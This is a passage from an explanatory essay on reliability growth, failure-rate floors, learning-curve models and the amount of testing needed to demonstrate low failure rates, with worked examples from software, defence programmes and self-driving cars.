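Calculating the bound requires an estimate of N, but not the individual rates or a curve fitted to past failures. It assumes that use of the machine does not change and that every fix works. For the machine with 1,365 faults, the upper bound after a million hours is 0.5 failures per 1,000 hours. The mixed-rate machine in the table has 0.38.

The bound on the failure rate halves with every doubling of test time. A power law with an exponent below 1 falls more slowly, so it must eventually cross the bound. If a prototype starts with 100 faults, fails 20 times in its first 1,000 hours and follows Duane's law with b = 0.4, the line meets the bound at about 6,500 hours, when about 61 faults have appeared. After that, the true failure rate must be lower than the line. An exponent below 1 can continue indefinitely only if rare faults are effectively endless, repairs fail, or new faults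 keep being added.

A finite number of faults, N, is more plausible for a pump than for a self-driving car, which may meet a nearly endless supply of rare situations on public roads. Some software has also shown no sign of running out of faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-high Dependability for Software-based Systems*, compared the time spent testing a program with the mean time between failures (MTBF) it had reached. Bishop and Bloomfield note that the ratio of testing time to MTBF has kept rising in practice, although with N faults it can never exceed N/e. Under a power law with b = 0.4, the ratio rises without limit. For the prototype, it is 12 after 1,000 hours of testing, 48 after 10,000 and 190 after 100,000.

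The bound has held up fairly well against real records. In one experiment, researchers tested three versions of a program against one another on random inputs and found 31 distinct faults. Most intervals between failures were longer than the bound, and the one that fell far short came from a fault introduced by a correction. In field data from a Brazilian telephone exchange, the mean time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum the bound predicted. But Bishop and Bloomfield took the number of faults from the finished records, or assumed one and a half times the number found, so these checks were not true forecasts.

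### Where floors come from

Fixes often fail to remove a fault, and some faults never get a fix. The National Research Council describes a model, now common in American defence programmes, that separates the failure modes engineers will correct from those they will leave alone, often because of cost. It also allows each fix to remove only part of a mode's failure rate. If engineers find every mode they are willing to correct, the remaining rate is

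floor = rate of uncorrected modes + (1 − effectiveness of fixes) × original rate of corrected modes

Suppose a machine starts with 10 failures per 1,000 hours. Engineers leave alone the failure modes that cause 2 of them, and their fixes remove 80% of the other 8. The failure rate then cannot fall below 3.6 per 1,000 hours, so MTBF cannot rise above 278 hours however long the test runs. *Why Reliability Growth?*, a set of teaching notes, calls this limit the "growth potential" and attributes it to the design and to management's choice of what to correct. In the Air Force records that Oates and colleagues studied, about half of the failures had no known fix, so even perfect fixes for the rest could have done little more than double the MTBF.

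New faults also put a floor under the failure rate. Suppose software updates add one fault a week, and engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. In the long run, engineers must remove faults as fast as updates add them, so the machine fails about once a week, no matter how often each fault would cause a failure. If most of the new faults are rare, the failure rate may take years to climb to that level, and the team may meanwhile believe its updates are harmless.

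Slow diagnosis has a less lasting effect. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if a fault has to cause several failures before engineers can identify it, the bound is multiplied by that number of failures. With five failures per fault, it becomes 5N/(eT), which still falls toward zero as T grows. The effect of a single faulty repair also fades, because continued testing will probably expose the fault it introduced.

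### The same formula for learners

The sum over faults also describes a learner that memorises examples. In the model of Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, each example is one item from a long list, such as a word to classify. The learner gets an item right if it has seen it before and wrong if it has not. If an item makes up a share θ of all examples, the chance that it is missing from the first n is (1 − θ)^n, so

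expected error after n examples = sum of θ × (1 − θ)^n over all items

When θ is small, (1 − θ)^n is close to e^(−θn), so this is approximately the formula for faults, with θ in place of λ and n in place of T. An item the learner has never seen corresponds to a fault that has never caused a failure.

If all items are equally common, error falls exponentially. Many real lists instead follow Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank. When frequency is proportional to rank^−(1+a), error falls as n^−b with b = a/(1 + a), so b is 0.5 when a = 1 and 0.09 when a = 0.1. Frequencies would have to fall roughly as rank^−1.1 to rank^−1.5 to produce the exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues measured.

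The power law also stops holding when the list of things to learn is finite. Hutter calculated the learning curve for the words in a book, and a power law fitted it reasonably well until most of the vocabulary had appeared. Error then fell faster, and in the end exponentially. Wrong labels have the opposite effect, because they keep error from falling below a certain level.

Hutter also shows that averaging can make an exponential decline look like a power law. For a list of equally common items, the error falls exponentially, but the average error since the start eventually falls as a power law with an exponent of 1. Similarly, an early burst of failures can produce a straight line on Duane's plot.

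Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic for deep learning, since a learner that only memorises can't apply what it knows to anything new. The shape of the curve can change when the learner has to find general rules. According to *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), error follows an S-curve when hidden rules build each example in layers. The number of examples needed to reach the steepest point of the curve grows exponentially with the number of layers.

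Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and less on the learner. His model, which he also applies to people and organisations, gives the same exponent as Hutter's. It adds forgetting as another source of floors. If each encounter gives a learner a 90% chance of mastering an unfamiliar situation and a 10% chance of forgetting a familiar one, the learner levels off at knowing 90% of the cases it meets. Like Hutter's, the model leaves out generalisation.

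Testers can choose which situations a machine is trained on. In Novikov's example, four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of a machine's work. Ten training examples drawn in those proportions leave a 6.8% chance that the next case is new to the machine. The best mix gives the rarest situation 14% of the training instead of 5%, and cuts that chance to 4.0%. With only five examples, the best mix leaves out the rarest situation. Testers who look for rare cases can therefore improve a machine faster than ordinary use would, and a line fitted to ordinary use won't predict their progress.

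### A different explanation for cost

Economists and physicists have explained Wright's law without mentioning faults. John Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) treats improvement as a random search, in which a firm tries new production methods one at a time and keeps the cheapest. After n trials, the chance that the next method is cheaper than all the earlier ones is 1/(n + 1), so improvements become rarer as the firm gains experience.

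The exponent depends on how common very cheap methods are. If the chance that a random method costs less than c is proportional to c^k when c is small, the lowest cost found after n trials falls roughly as n^(−1/k). Wright's 20% learning rate corresponds to an exponent of 0.32, which requires k to be about 3. To halve its cost, the firm then has to find a method about eight or nine times as rare as its current best.

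*Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) applies the idea to products with many parts. In its model, an engineer who changes one part also changes the cost of every part that depends on it, and keeps the change only if the combined cost of those parts falls. In a simple case, where each change affects d parts and k = 1, cost falls as a power law with exponent 1/d. When d = 3, the learning rate is about 21%. Products whose parts depend less on one another should therefore improve faster.

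The search and fault models can produce the same line on a log-log plot, but improvement has a different cause in each. In the fault model, engineers learn only from failures. In the search models, a firm can lower its costs by trying new methods before it has sold any units. The limits also differ, because a search ends at the cheapest method that exists, while reliability growth ends when engineers have no more faults they can find and fix. Neither kind of model requires a product's cost and failure rate to fall with the same exponent.

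Novikov likewise concludes that the shape of a learning curve alone can't show what produced it. A power law can come from situations that occur at different frequencies, from people who learn at different speeds (as in averages of individual practice curves), or from a training problem whose parts a computer solves at different speeds. A forecaster therefore needs other evidence, such as a log that lists the cause of each failure. If the fault model is right, most of the later failures in the log should have causes that nobody had seen before.

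### Three forecasts from two points

Suppose a machine fails on 10% of attempts after 1,000 trials and on 5% after 10,000. A power law, a power law with a floor of 4%, and an exponential can all fit both points exactly.

| Trials of experience | Power law | Power law with a 4% floor | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 4.1% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
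| 100,000 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 1.25% | 4.03% | practically 0 |

The plain power law has an exponent of 0.30, so error halves with each tenfold increase in experience. With the floor, only 6 of the initial 10 percentage points of error can disappear, and that part shrinks by a factor of six with each tenfold increase. Under the exponential, error halves every 9,000 trials. At one million trials, the forecast is about 12,500 errors per million attempts under the plain power law, about 40,300 with the floor, and none under the exponential.

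One more measurement at 20,000 trials, using about 800 test attempts, would distinguish the exponential from the power law. Detecting the 4% floor would take about 12,000 attempts at that stage, but only about 900 at 100,000 trials. Waiting for more experience therefore takes less testing than measuring the early points very precisely, provided nobody has to rely on the forecast in the meantime.

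Even if the plain power law were certain to hold, the forecast would still be uncertain. If each of the two original error rates came from a test of 1,000 attempts, chance alone could put the forecast error rate at one million trials anywhere from about 0.5% to 3%. Any error in the slope affects the forecast more the further the line is extended.

*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) assumes that the rate of deaths in self-driving cars follows a power law and has to fall by a factor of two million. At an exponent of 0.5, this would take 4 trillion miles, somewhat more than Americans drive in a year. At 0.3, it would take about 10^21 miles, or more than 300 million years of American driving. NIST considers both exponents normal for reliability tests, so the calculation can't support a forecast of when such cars will be safe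 enough.

### How much testing proves a low failure rate?

Direct testing avoids the choice of curve, but it takes a long time when failures are rare. If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). That chance is 5% when np is about 3. A clean record of n trials is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about

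3 / n

A robot arm has to pick up 300 parts without dropping one to show an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, applied this rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. A fleet of 3,000 could do it in five months, so this is easier for a company that already runs a large commercial service than for one that wants proof before it starts.

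A record with no deaths requires the fewest miles. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure. It would not show that they match human drivers on deaths, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare fatal mistake.

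Littlewood and Strigini considered far stricter targets, such as the limit of at most one failure per billion hours that regulators expect of the most critical aircraft systems. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also showed that if engineers start with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then see no failure in t hours, the chance of another t hours without a failure is only about 50%.

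Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, if people trust it. Zhao and colleagues calculated that an assessor who was already 90% confident that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who started with 10% confidence would need 476 million. Most of the saving therefore comes from the initial confidence, which has to rest on something like a formal check of a simple emergency-braking system.

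### When the machine or its surroundings change

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test, but improving the machine changes that rate. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a month without a death and receives new software every month. Each version's record shows only that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. To add up the miles of several versions, the company has to argue that no update made the cars more dangerous.

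That argument is sometimes reasonable. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a separate safety system, which stays the same while the rest of the software changes, could keep the overall rate roughly constant. But the updates may also change the dangers it has to handle. And if a death occurs, the company will probably redesign the car, which can make the earlier record obsolete.

A change of surroundings alters the rate of every fault at once. A fault that only snow can trigger has a rate of zero in a dry city, so driving there will never expose it. Bishop and Bloomfield show that the reliability of a program with several separate uses can drop sharply whenever a new use begins. Over many uses the drops average out, and their bound holds again once the program has covered every use. The telephone exchange behaved much like this, since some of its worst results came after years of service and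 seemed to follow the installation of new exchanges.

Engineers sometimes allow for such a drop. A typical American defence plan described by the National Research Council aims for an MTBF of 90 hours at the end of development to achieve 81 hours in realistic trials, an allowance of 10%. A fixed allowance can cover a modest change in conditions, but a machine that enters a new setting has to build up part of its record again. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles on dry roads and 100,000 in snow has 100,000 miles of experience with faults that only snow triggers.
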